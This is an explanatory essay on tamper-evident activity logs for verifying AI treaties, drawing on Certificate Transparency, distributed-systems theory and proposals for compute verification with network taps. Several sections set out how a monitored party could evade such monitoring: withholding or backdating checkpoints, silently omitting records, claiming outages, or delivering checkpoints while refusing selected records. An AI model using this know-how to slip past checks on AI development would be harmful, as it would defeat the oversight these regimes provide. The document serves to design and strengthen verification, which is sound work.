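# Log withholding, publication deadlines and gaps in AI treaty activity logs

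## Activity logs, checkpoints and the AI agreements that might use them

An activity log is an append-only record of which jobs a data center ran, which chips it used, and when each job started and ended. Append-only means that the log's keeper can add records at the end but cannot change or delete earlier ones without leaving evidence. A treaty that restricts AI development could require a state or company, the monitored party, to keep such a log and send checkpoints, which are short signed summaries of it, to a verifier. The verifier might be an international body or a rival state.

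The arrangement works only while the verifier keeps receiving checkpoints. A gap is a period for which the verifier lacks checkpoints or records that were due. It may have an innocent cause, such as a server crash, a broken cable or a power failure, but a government with something to hide can falsely claim one of these. A treaty therefore needs rules that set how late checkpoints and records can be, how much missing logging the parties will tolerate, and what happens when those limits are exceeded.

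No treaty of this kind was in force in December 2026. The nearest working model is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. The diplomatic precedents come from nuclear arms control and include cases where a state stopped sending monitoring data.

### One log, from eight records to ten

For example, a data center that has run eight jobs might have one record for each. Record 3 might list the job's start and end times, the 512 chips it ran on, and the model involved.

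The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, changing a single comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. So a verifier who holds only the hash of record 3 can check whether anyone has altered the record when it is
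 disclosed a year later. The verifier can't work out the record from the hash, provided the record contains something too random to guess.

Sending the verifier a separate hash for every record would work, but the pile grows with the log. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, boils the pile down to one hash. The log's keeper hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and goes on pairing until a single value, the root, remains. With H for the hash function and h1 to h10 for the hashes of the ten records:

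```
Pairs:             A = H(h1,h2)   B = H(h3,h4)   C = H(h5,h6)   D = H(h7,h8)
Fours:             E = H(A,B)     F = H(C,D)
Root of eight:     R8 = H(E,F)

Two new records:   G = H(h9,h10)
Root of ten:       R10 = H(R8,G)
```

A checkpoint consists of the root R8, the number of records (eight), the time, and the keeper's digital signature on all three. Certificate Transparency's term for this is a signed tree head. It stays small however long the log gets, and it commits the keeper to one exact list of eight records in one order. The keeper cannot later deny issuing it, because only the holder of the secret signing key could have made the signature.

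Suppose the verifier wants to see record 3. The keeper hands over the record with an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h4, A and F. The verifier hashes the record to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get B, combines A with B to get E, and combines E with F. If the result equals the signed R8, record 3 was in the log, in that position, when the keeper signed. The verifier learns nothing about the contents of the other seven records, which matters when they describe a rival's military or commercial jobs. Even in a log of about a million records, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

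Then a ninth job comes in. Keepers of busy logs prefer to add records in batches, so the keeper first issues a receipt, a signed promise that record 9 will be in the log within a fixed time. (In Certificate Transparency, the receipt is called a signed certificate timestamp and the time limit is called the maximum merge delay.) After the deadline, whoever holds the receipt can ask for an inclusion proof. If the keeper doesn't provide one, the holder still has a signed promise that the keeper has not shown it kept.

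Once record 10 is in as well, the keeper signs a new checkpoint over R10. Has anyone touched the first eight records in the meantime? To settle that, the keeper supplies a consistency proof, which in this case is the single hash G. The verifier combines the old root R8 with G and compares the result with R10. A match means that the new log begins with the same eight records in the same order. Had the keeper rewritten record 3, then h3, B, E and the root of the first eight would all have changed, and the keeper could not find any value of G that joins the old checkpoint to the new one. (One hash is enough because eight is a power of two. Other sizes need a few more.)

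### Certificate Transparency in outline

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser accepts one from any authority it trusts. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency in response. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to several public logs. The logs' operators, including Google, Cloudflare and some of the authorities, send back receipts, which the authorities normally include in the finished certificate. Security companies and researchers run programs called monitors, which download every new entry, check each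 checkpoint against the one before, and alert owners of web addresses to certificates they didn't request.

A certificate authority that has made a mistake would rather not advertise it, so the pressure to log comes from browser makers. Since 2018, Chrome has refused new public certificates that lack receipts from recognised logs. Apple adopted a similar rule the same year, and Firefox followed in 2025. Authorities log because a certificate that Chrome refuses is close to worthless. Browser makers enforce the rule because false certificates harm their own users and because enforcement takes little effort. The browser already holds the recognised logs' public keys and can check a receipt without contacting anybody. Browser makers also decide which logs to recognise, and they can drop one that misbehaves.

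### What an AI activity log would record, and who would write it

A treaty verifier would be in a weaker position than Chrome. A browser maker can stop relying on one log and use others, but a verifier that distrusts China's log can't monitor another country in its place. In Certificate Transparency, the organisation that submits a record is often not the one that keeps the log, so a receipt is a promise to an outsider. If a monitored party both wrote the entries and kept the log, its receipts would be promises to itself. Who makes the entries therefore matters at least as much as what they contain.

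What activity logs must contain depends on the agreement's rules. The strictest published rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by present standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. They describe both thresholds as open to negotiation,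 and expect a run of a given size to produce more capable models as methods improve.

These thresholds imply that a log needs at least three entries per job: the amount of computation, whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one, and which run the job belonged to. The verifier needs the last entry because a run is lawful only while its total computation stays under 10^24, and a developer can spread it over many jobs and many weeks. The verifier therefore has to add up the records for each run. Missing records can only make the sum too low, so losing them can only help the monitored party.

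*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August 2026 article by the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a milder agreement. In its reference case, which is a thought experiment and not a draft treaty, the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above some quantity of computation, and to allow such runs only under monitoring. Daley gives no figure for the threshold. Neither country would have to stop developing anything, but each would get warning of what the other was about to do. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to generate tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare it with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access to a site where something looked wrong.

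In the case Daley describes, the companies under scrutiny write their own log entries. Tamper-evidence protects a record only once it is in the log, so it doesn't help with jobs that nobody recorded. This is presumably why the secretariat also gets the chip inventories. Daley also points out that patterns of chip availability and outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. An honest operator whose data center really failed therefore has a legitimate reason to be vague about it, but one would expect a dishonest operator to be vague too. In Daley's view, a regime provides information but no warning if it detects a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

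*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, also from MIRI, proposes that a machine make the log entries. The draft assumes the worst case, two hostile states with first-rate hackers, neither of which trusts chips made by the other. Its main instrument is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The verifier's tap sits on the link between a group of AI servers and everything outside. It hashes the passing data a few packets at a time, without identifying whether the data belongs to a user's question, a model's answer or a software update. The hashes leave over an optical fiber that splits in two, so that both sides receive the same stream. The monitored party recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap is not leaking anything else.

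The plaintext traffic never leaves the facility. The monitored party stores it, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of claims about which hashes belong to which piece of work. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the monitored party must feed the matching plaintext into an isolated set of computers on its own premises, some trusted by each side. These computers re-run the work, check it against the treaty's rules, and release little more than a verdict. If the plaintext is missing or does not match its hash, the monitored party fails the challenge.

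For servers that only run finished models, Cankaya thinks one tap could cover as few as a few hundred chips. Training needs either a larger perimeter or taps on the far faster networks inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which Cankaya points to, describes a tap design that covers a whole cluster and monitors the data center's connection to the outside world.

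This design answers the worry about promises to oneself, because the verifier holds a hash of the traffic almost as soon as the traffic exists, but it still depends on the hashes being delivered. They leave through equipment that the monitored party controls and that is meant to strip out hidden signals. The tap sends no timestamps, since spare digits could smuggle data, so each side records when a hash arrives. The verifier might therefore struggle to tell a delay on the line from a pause in the work. Cankaya expects a verifier to notice if the hashes stopped, and asks whether the taps should also sign Merkle roots over the running sequence, so that the monitored party could not quietly drop a few. With signed roots, the stream of hashes would closely resemble the log described above, including its checkpoints. The draft also warns that a cheater can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction.

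Cankaya has since called this version outdated. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data without showing the data, seem likely to be usable sooner than was assumed in the draft, and there may be less invasive ways to capture evidence than taps. Either change would make the evidence easier to collect or check, but the verifier would still have to receive it.

Some of the verification hardware is already being tested. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with re-computation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. That is far smaller than a national fleet of data centers. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures.

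### The agreements that exist

Governments have agreed to much less than any of these proposals requires. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. The American statement has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI", because the Trump administration uses that term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what either side would notify the other about.

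The dialogue has since begun, if Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, is right in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which reports remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Neither government has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In any case, the rule concerns who gives orders, so a log of training runs would be little help in checking compliance.

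China has also sought support from a wider group. According to Quartz (2026), 29 countries signed on to a new AI cooperation initiative at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

None of this amounts to a limit on AI training, and no government has announced negotiations on an activity log. Most of the pressure for something firmer comes from outside government. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites their letter and recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That work would be the obvious place to introduce a log. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Daley assumes a shared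 interest in warning but does not claim to show that one exists.

Suppose a treaty with an activity log were in force, and the verifier held a checkpoint covering the first eight records. The next checkpoint is due on Tuesday, but it does not arrive, and the monitored party reports a power failure. The old checkpoint and the inclusion proofs under it are still valid, but they only prove what the log contains, so the verifier cannot use them to find out what the chips have been doing since Monday. This leaves open what should happen when a checkpoint does not arrive.

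## Withholding compared with outage, delay, omission and contradiction

Withholding means deliberately not publishing a checkpoint or record that exists or should exist. The verifier can't observe it directly because it can't see intent. It sees one of five things: no checkpoint arrives, a checkpoint arrives late, checkpoints arrive on time but the log doesn't grow, a record the keeper promised is missing, or two signed checkpoints conflict. Each can have an innocent cause, but they leave very different evidence.

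If nothing arrives on Tuesday, the verifier has Monday's checkpoint and its own note that no other came.

If the checkpoint arrives on Thursday, a consistency proof will confirm that the first eight records are intact. The verifier has less reason to trust the ninth, because the keeper can rewrite everything logged since Monday until it signs a checkpoint or receipt and someone else receives it. A two-day delay therefore gives the keeper two days to decide what to record about Tuesday.

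A log that has stopped growing is easy to overlook because its checkpoints can still arrive on time. For example, Tuesday's checkpoint may have a new date but the same root as Monday's, and still cover eight records. The data center may have been idle, the logging software may have crashed while the chips kept working, or the keeper may have run jobs without logging them. Power readings might help distinguish these cases. If the treaty makes each checkpoint a declaration that the log is complete up to that time, an unchanged checkpoint is still more useful to the verifier than a missing one, because the keeper has signed a claim that later evidence could refute.

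An inclusion proof shows that a record is in a log, but a log that stores records in order of arrival has no equally short proof that a record is absent. Suppose a cloud customer holds a receipt for record 9, and the keeper later signs a checkpoint that seems to leave it out. To prove the omission, the verifier needs the hashes of all the records. It can then rebuild the root, confirm that it matches the signed checkpoint, and see that h9 isn't among the hashes. If the keeper refuses to supply them, the verifier can't do this check and is again dealing with a keeper's silence.

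Detecting withholding also requires someone other than the log's keeper to hold a receipt for the missing entry. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*, points out that submitting test certificates to a log and checking that they appear works only when nobody is acting in bad faith, since a malicious operator can publish the tests and hide something else. Chrome therefore audits receipts from certificates that people encounter on the web. Most jobs in a data center are not seen by any outsider, so only the log's keeper would hold a receipt to check.

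| What the verifier sees | What it holds afterwards | An innocent explanation | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint arrives | Its own note that nothing came | Power failure, cut cable, fault at the verifier's end | Nothing about the missing checkpoint |
| A checkpoint arrives late | The signed checkpoint and a note of its arrival time | Slow network, backlog after an outage | That the older records are unchanged, but usually not when the keeper sent it |
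| The log doesn't grow | Signed checkpoints with the same root and later dates | Idle data center, broken logging software | That the log stood still, but not that the chips did |
| A promised record is missing | A signed receipt, a later checkpoint and perhaps the list of record hashes | Software fault, lost batch of records | With the list, that the record is absent; without it, only that the keeper made a promise |
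| Two checkpoints conflict | Two signatures on incompatible summaries | Corrupted data, a restart from an old backup | The conflict itself |

### Why a contradiction can be proved

Suppose the verifier holds Monday's checkpoint with the root R8, and a neutral country holds a checkpoint from the same keeper that also covers eight records but has a different root. The same list always produces the same root, so the keeper must have signed two different lists. Anyone with the keeper's public key can confirm this from the two checkpoints alone. They don't have to trust the verifier, and when or how the messages travelled doesn't matter.

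The proof is harder when the two checkpoints differ in size. If the second checkpoint covers ten records and the first eight have changed, an outsider needs the record hashes to detect the change, and the keeper can ignore a request for them. A careful, dishonest keeper would therefore avoid signing two different checkpoints of the same size.

Even a perfect proof of contradiction doesn't establish motive. In June 2021 a single bit changed in a Certificate Transparency log called Yeti 2022, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, describes how his monitoring program computed a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries and found that it didn't match the signed one. He traced the mismatch to one entry, took its correct hash, and flipped each bit in turn until one version fitted the tree. The operator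 couldn't repair the log. Finding an entry to match the wrong hash would have meant breaking the hash function, and signing a corrected checkpoint of the same size would have created the kind of contradiction that monitors look for. The fault was permanent and provable even though the operator was honest, whereas an operator that unplugs its server leaves no proof of what happened.

### Safety, liveness and the effect of a deadline

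Computer scientists have studied this asymmetry since the 1970s. In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of promise about a running system: a safety property, that something bad never happens, and a liveness property, that something good eventually happens. "The keeper never signs two different lists of the same length" is a safety property, and "The keeper will publish another checkpoint" is a liveness property.

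Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. In words close to their formulas:

```
Safety:    if a run is not in P, then some finite beginning of it
           is such that no continuation could be in P.

Liveness:  every finite beginning whatsoever has some
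           continuation that is in P.
```

A keeper breaks a safety property at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the breach. There is no such moment for a liveness property, because the keeper might still publish tomorrow, however long the verifier has waited. A verifier only ever has a finite record, and *Reactive Safety* (2011) notes that a program watching such a record can check safety but can never conclude that a system has violated liveness.

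Most real duties combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves the same result by another route. The duty to "publish a consistent log", for example, forbids contradictions, which is safety, and requires publication, which is liveness. A keeper that stops publishing altogether still satisfies the safety requirement.

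A deadline changes this, as follows:

1. Start with the promise "after each checkpoint, the keeper will publish another". Monday's checkpoint is out, and by Friday nothing has followed. If the keeper publishes on Saturday, it has kept its word. The same is true a year later.
2. Add a time limit. With 24 hours as an example, the promise becomes "after each checkpoint, the keeper will publish another within 24 hours".
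3. Include a clock in the record, so that every state has a time attached. If Monday's checkpoint came out at noon, the limit expires at noon on Tuesday.
4. Look at the record at that moment. It contains no second checkpoint, and nothing the keeper does from then on can place one before noon. Every continuation breaks the promise, which is exactly the condition for safety.

Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a requirement to respond within a certain time has many of the characteristics of safety, because time passes whether or not the system does anything. Designers of systems that have to assign blame also rely on deadlines. In *Accountable Liveness*, Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues (2025) wanted to identify which computers had stalled a shared ledger. They first had to replace "eventually" with a deadline, since nobody could ever establish that a promise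 to act "eventually" had been broken.

There is a catch in step 4. The promise concerns publishing, but the verifier only sees what arrives. The treaty could instead require that the checkpoint reach the verifier by noon. The verifier could then see the breach for itself, but the keeper would be answering for cables it may not control. Or the treaty could require the keeper to send the checkpoint by noon, in which case only the keeper knows whether it complied. A deadline fixes the moment of the breach, but it can't establish who caused it, and it doesn't give the verifier anything to show a third country. (A keeper can give itself away by signing a checkpoint whose own date is too late, which the next section takes up.)

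### Slow or dead

If noon passes with no message from the keeper's server, the server may have failed or the message may still be on its way. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied networks where every message eventually arrives but there is no upper limit on how long it can take. A computer waiting for a message on such a network can't tell whether the sender has crashed or is merely "very slow", because either could explain a silence of any length. On a network that also loses messages, the sender may be working normally and its message may have been lost.

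Chandra and Toueg worked around the uncertainty with a component called a failure detector, which is allowed to be wrong. In the simplest version, every computer regularly sends the others a message meaning "I am alive". If a message is overdue, the receiver puts the sender on a list of suspects. If the message then arrives, the receiver takes the sender off the list and allows it more time in future. A good detector eventually suspects every computer that has crashed, and limits its mistakes about the others.

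Regular checkpoints can serve the same purpose, provided the keeper has to send them even when no job has run. Otherwise the verifier couldn't tell an idle data center from a dead connection. But two features of Chandra and Toueg's design need care in a treaty. It assumes that computers may crash but never send false messages. It also allows more time after every false alarm, which is sensible with an unreliable server but unwise with an adversary, who could send checkpoints slightly later each week until the verifier was waiting days before raising an alarm.

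They also insist that a wrong suspicion must not stop a healthy computer from doing its work. They contrast this with Isis, an earlier system that forced a wrongly suspected computer to shut down, which made the suspicion true. A treaty that closed a data center after one missed deadline would handle suspicion the same way Isis did.

### Suspected and exposed

Real adversaries lie, and *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that accounts for this in networks whose members don't trust each other. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. It signs summaries of this log and attaches them to its messages, much as a keeper signs checkpoints. A few other members act as its witnesses. They collect the summaries, request the log entries behind them, and replay those entries on a correct copy of the software to check whether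 the computer behaved as it should have.

PeerReview has separate verdicts for silence and provable misconduct. A computer is "exposed" if somebody holds signed evidence against it, such as two summaries that don't belong to the same log. That verdict is permanent, and any member can check the evidence. A computer is "suspected" if it hasn't answered a message or a request, and the suspicion lasts until it answers. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that silence never provides a "smoking gun", so their system can't expose a computer that ignores messages but never sends a wrong one.

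PeerReview discourages silence through a procedure called a challenge. The accuser must send the witnesses enough evidence to show that an honest computer could answer. Two signed summaries from different times are enough, for example, because an honest computer must have all the log entries between them. The witnesses pass the challenge on to the accused computer, which is cleared if it replies with entries that fit both summaries and exposed as faulty if the entries don't fit. If it doesn't reply, it stays suspected, and the other members stop dealing with it.

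A verifier could copy most of this on Tuesday afternoon. It could send the state a challenge through several neutral countries, attach Monday's checkpoint and the customer's receipt for record 9, and ask for a checkpoint that covers both. A state whose power had failed could answer once the power returned, but one that had rewritten its log would have to either reveal the rewrite or remain under suspicion.

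PeerReview's members can refuse to deal with a suspect until it cooperates, but a verifier can't isolate the state it is supposed to be monitoring, or at least not easily. Past suspicion also has no effect in PeerReview, so a computer that answers nobody for four days and responds on the fifth is fully trusted again. A treaty that copied this rule would need a separate tally of how long each gap lasted.

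### "We sent it" and "we received nothing"

So far the state has admitted that it sent no checkpoint, but it might instead insist that it sent one. Blockchain researchers call a closely related difficulty the data-availability problem. A blockchain is a shared ledger that grows in blocks. Many users download only a short header for each block, which contains a Merkle root, and rely on better-equipped computers to check the transactions behind it. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) describes how a dishonest block producer can publish the header, withhold the data that anyone would need to find a fraudulent transaction, and release that data much later.

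Feist (2019), in *Primer on data availability checks*, explains that the better-equipped computers can't simply raise the alarm when data is withheld, because they have no way to prove it. The producer can also upload the data as soon as someone complains. Anyone who checks afterwards finds everything in place and can't tell whether the producer was late or the complaint was false, so it would be unfair to punish either party. Because false complaints go unpunished, a troublemaker can swamp the system with them.

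The same dispute could easily arise over a checkpoint. The deadline is noon on Tuesday, and at 12:05 the verifier announces that it has received nothing. At 12:10 the state posts a valid checkpoint dated 11:50 and says that it sent this one on time. A third country checking at one o'clock finds a good signature and a plausible date, but the state chose the date itself. The evidence would be the same whether the state waited for the complaint and then backdated the checkpoint, the verifier received it at 11:50 and is lying to embarrass a rival, or a router dropped the message and everyone is telling the truth.

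Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Vigil* that outsiders can't distinguish a sender who withholds a message from a recipient who pretends not to have received it, even on a network that never loses or delays anything. Their proof constructs two histories. In one, a dishonest sender sends nothing to certain recipients. In the other, the sender is honest and those recipients discard its messages. Everyone else sees the same traffic in both histories, so no rule based on that traffic can tell them apart. The result assumes that outsiders can't watch the connection itself and can't rule out dishonesty by the recipients who complain.

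Signed acknowledgements settle part of the dispute. In PeerReview, the recipient of every message must return a signature showing that it has logged the message, and a sender that doesn't get one can turn to the recipient's witnesses. If the verifier acknowledged each checkpoint this way, it couldn't later deny having received one. It could still refuse to sign, though, and the parties would then argue about why Tuesday's checkpoint had no acknowledgement.

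A public notice board that both sides trust would help more. The treaty could require the keeper to post each checkpoint there by noon, and private delivery would no longer matter. But *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) proves that a timestamping service, even one as widely witnessed as Bitcoin, can't identify who is to blame when a ledger stalls unless it holds the full data. A checkpoint is small enough to post in full, so the board could settle whether it appeared on time, but the records behind it are too large and secret to post, and the board wouldn't show whether the keeper still had them.

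### Several independent recipients

Without a board that both sides trust, the keeper could send each checkpoint to several recipients in different countries, who would each sign a statement at noon saying whether it had arrived. Cheng and colleagues give the basic rule that if at most *f* of the recipients would lie, *f* + 1 reports of non-receipt must include an honest one. On a network that always delivers in time, that honest report proves the keeper was at fault.

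This rule is far too harsh for real networks, which lose messages. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with 2% packet loss, the rule led to false accusations against 91.2% of the honest computers. Requiring reports from more than half of the participants cut that share to 0.002%.

Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty has five institutes that each receive a daily checkpoint, that at most one of them might lie, and that each independently misses 2% of the checkpoints. If two reports of non-receipt are enough for a finding against the keeper, and all five institutes are honest, a blameless keeper will face about 1.4 false findings a year. If the treaty requires three reports, the keeper will face about one every 35 years. If one institute falsely reports non-receipt every day, the two-report rule produces about 28 false findings a year, and the three-report rule a little under one. Resending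 lost messages would lower all of these figures. The calculation assumes independent losses, so a failure that hits several institutes at once would raise them.

Repeated failures can support a firmer conclusion. Lewis-Pye and colleagues show how to identify culprits if fewer than half of the participants are dishonest and the network works properly more than half of the time. When messages arrive on time, honest participants never accuse each other, so a majority never accuses an honest one. If a majority accuses a participant in more than half of the periods, that participant must therefore be at fault. They also prove that any protocol with the usual guarantees needs both conditions. Their theorems concern shared ledgers, so they apply to a treaty only by analogy, but the analogy is discouraging for a purely bilateral agreement, because one dishonest party is already half of the participants.

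Extra recipients are useful even when they can't agree on whom to blame. If the state sends the checkpoint to Brazil and Switzerland but not to the verifier, either country can forward it, and the signature is as valid as if the state had sent it directly. Cheng and colleagues object that forwarding lets the sender keep its good standing and try again. That matters to them because they want to punish selective silence, whereas a treaty verifier mainly wants the checkpoint.

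A user can have the checkpoint without having the records. Al-Bassam and colleagues address this problem on blockchains. The producer encodes the data with enough redundancy that it must withhold about a quarter of the pieces to hide any of the data. Each user then requests a few pieces at random. Fifteen requests reveal the withholding with a probability of about 99%, and every user finds out directly, without having to judge between an accuser and an accused. An activity log could use this method if the keeper gave out encrypted records, but few governments would want rivals to store them. A keeper could also answer the first few requests and stop before anyone had enough pieces to rebuild the whole, a weakness that Al-Bassam and colleagues acknowledge.

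How many of the recipients might lie is a political judgement. Five institutes are not independent if three of them depend on the same government for money, or if their connections all run through the same exchange. If they are independent and honest, and none of them received anything on Tuesday, the state can no longer claim that it sent the checkpoint, but it can still say that the power failed. Both *Vigil* and *Accountable Liveness* would count a computer without power as faulty, just like one whose owner had switched off the connection. The institutes can establish that nothing came out of the data center, but somebody has to examine the site or look for a pattern in the silences to learn why.

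## The inclusion deadline for a record

A checkpoint that arrives on time can still leave out the latest jobs. Besides a deadline for publishing checkpoints, a treaty therefore needs an inclusion deadline, which is the longest time allowed between accepting a record and covering it with a checkpoint. Certificate Transparency has had an inclusion deadline since 2013, called the maximum merge delay (MMD). Operators have missed it repeatedly, and the people who run the system have argued for years about what it requires. Treaty drafters can learn from both the failures and the arguments.

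### A receipt now, a record later

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the original standard, known as RFC 6962, requires a log that receives a valid certificate to return a receipt immediately and add the certificate to its Merkle tree within the maximum merge delay. The operator chooses the length of the delay, and 24 hours became the convention. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), a later revision by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), requires the log to give the record a position, calculate the new root, and sign it before the delay ends. The revision sets no upper limit on the delay so that operators can experiment.

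Laurie, in an article also called *Certificate Transparency*, recalls that the designers originally hoped to avoid the delay by having each log return an inclusion proof in response to a submission. But a log that has to survive the loss of a data center needs copies in several places, and the copies must agree on the order of the records before anyone can calculate a root. Agreement is usually quick, but Laurie expected network and server failures to stretch it to hours or possibly days, and certificate authorities refused to wait that long before issuing a certificate. A log can issue a receipt before its copies agree on an order. It only has to sign the receipt, which takes a modern computer less than a millisecond, and copy the certificate to enough places to make sure it isn't lost in the meantime.

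Laurie describes a conflict of interest over how long the delay should be. Monitors want it short, because an operator colluding with a dishonest authority would presumably log a false certificate as late as possible. Operators want it long enough to recover from software faults. At the time of the article, the designers were considering a delay of between a few hours and a couple of days.

During the merge delay, an attacker can use a false certificate with a valid receipt, and no monitor can find it in the log. Laurie and colleagues wrote that the certificate could stay hidden for at most one maximum merge delay. The IETF doubled that limit in its revision because a log may also answer requests with a checkpoint that is already one maximum merge delay old.

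### What has to happen before the deadline

After an outage at one of DigiCert's logs in 2018, Kat Joyce of Google asked on Chrome's policy mailing list what an operator must have done when the time runs out. Is it enough to have signed a checkpoint that covers the record? Must the operator have published that checkpoint? Or must outsiders be able to download the record itself? The thread, Joyce (2018), *Maximum Merge Delay*, includes a timeline for a log with a 24-hour limit:

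- **0:00.** The log accepts a certificate and returns a receipt.
- **23:59.** The operator signs a checkpoint that covers the certificate, but doesn't publish it.
- **47:58.** The operator publishes the checkpoint, which is now 23 hours and 59 minutes old.

If signing is enough, this operator has broken no rule, yet nobody outside could see the certificate for almost two days. Joyce wanted to require publication within the 24 hours. Otherwise, an operator recovering from an outage could backdate a checkpoint and falsely claim to have met the deadline.

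Ryan Hurst, another participant, preferred to measure the log's internal state separately from whether outsiders could reach it. He agreed, though, that two days was too long for it to be hidden. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert asked which outsiders counted, because some monitors had shown the company's log as down for more than 24 hours and others had not. Download requests had meanwhile jumped from about 10 an hour to 600,000.

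Alex Cohn showed that a malicious log operator could meet the publication deadline and still hide an entry. The operator would publish the checkpoints and inclusion proofs on time, but return an error whenever somebody requested that entry. The operator could even send the entry to auditors who only check the mathematics, and refuse it to monitors who publish what they find. Joyce answered that Google's own tools download and publish every entry, though nobody had yet switched them on for the DigiCert log in question.

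Andrew Ayer, whose monitoring program later traced the flipped bit in Yeti 2022, proposed treating a missed deadline as an outage. Any time a certificate was overdue and nobody could retrieve it would count against the log's downtime allowance, whatever the cause. For a monitor, a certificate added late is no different from one the log adds promptly but can't deliver. Chrome has kept deadlines and downtime separate. According to Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, logs must be available 99% of the time, but meeting the merge deadline falls under "100% Correctness".

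A treaty would also have to choose whether the deadline applies to signing, publication or retrieval. Signing is a poor choice because the verifier can't see it. Retrieval of every record is unrealistic when the records describe military or commercial work. The remaining option is to require the monitored party to deliver a checkpoint covering the record to the verifier, with a separate duty to produce selected records on request. Without that separate duty, the party could use Cohn's loophole, delivering perfect checkpoints but claiming a disk failure whenever the verifier asked about a particular job.

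### How long logs took in practice

Gustafsson, Overier and colleagues, in *A First Look at the CT Landscape*, measured eleven logs up to December 2015. All of them had a 24-hour limit, although one had only adopted it unofficially. The study splits the delay into the time from receipt to signed checkpoint and the time from signing to publication, and treats a log as compliant if the two together stay under the limit. The median values varied widely:

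| Log | From receipt to signed checkpoint | From signing to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Izenpe, WoSign | 1 minute | Under 1 minute |
| Google's Pilot and Aviator | 1 hour | 22 minutes |
| Symantec's two logs | 6 hours | Under 1 minute |
| DigiCert | 1 hour | 12 hours |

DigiCert told Gustafsson and colleagues that it signed a checkpoint every hour and used the remaining time to synchronise servers in several data centers. Its usual total of about 13 hours was still well inside the limit. The other logs normally needed a quarter of the allowed time or much less. The unused time was a reserve for unusual delays, but it wasn't always enough. Google's Aviator log exceeded the limit by 2.2 hours in October 2016.

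Setting a treaty deadline much longer than the log's usual delay has a drawback. If a log normally includes a record within two minutes but one day takes 23 hours, the keeper has still met a 24-hour deadline and does not have to explain the delay. A verifier should therefore track the usual delay as well as the limit, and the treaty could let it ask about a sudden change without alleging a breach.

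### Adding the record before issuing the receipt

In the 2025 talk *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 log failures since 2016. In six, the log issued receipts for certificates it never added, and in another five it added certificates too late. Ayer blames six of the 23 on asynchronous merging, in which a log issues the receipt before adding the certificate, and suspects it in four more.

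Suppose 1,000 certificates arrive every second and the log can add only 600. If it issues a receipt for each one straight away, the backlog of certificates it has promised to add grows by 400 a second, or 1.44 million an hour. If the server then crashes and loses the backlog, the receipts are still valid but the operator no longer has the certificates.

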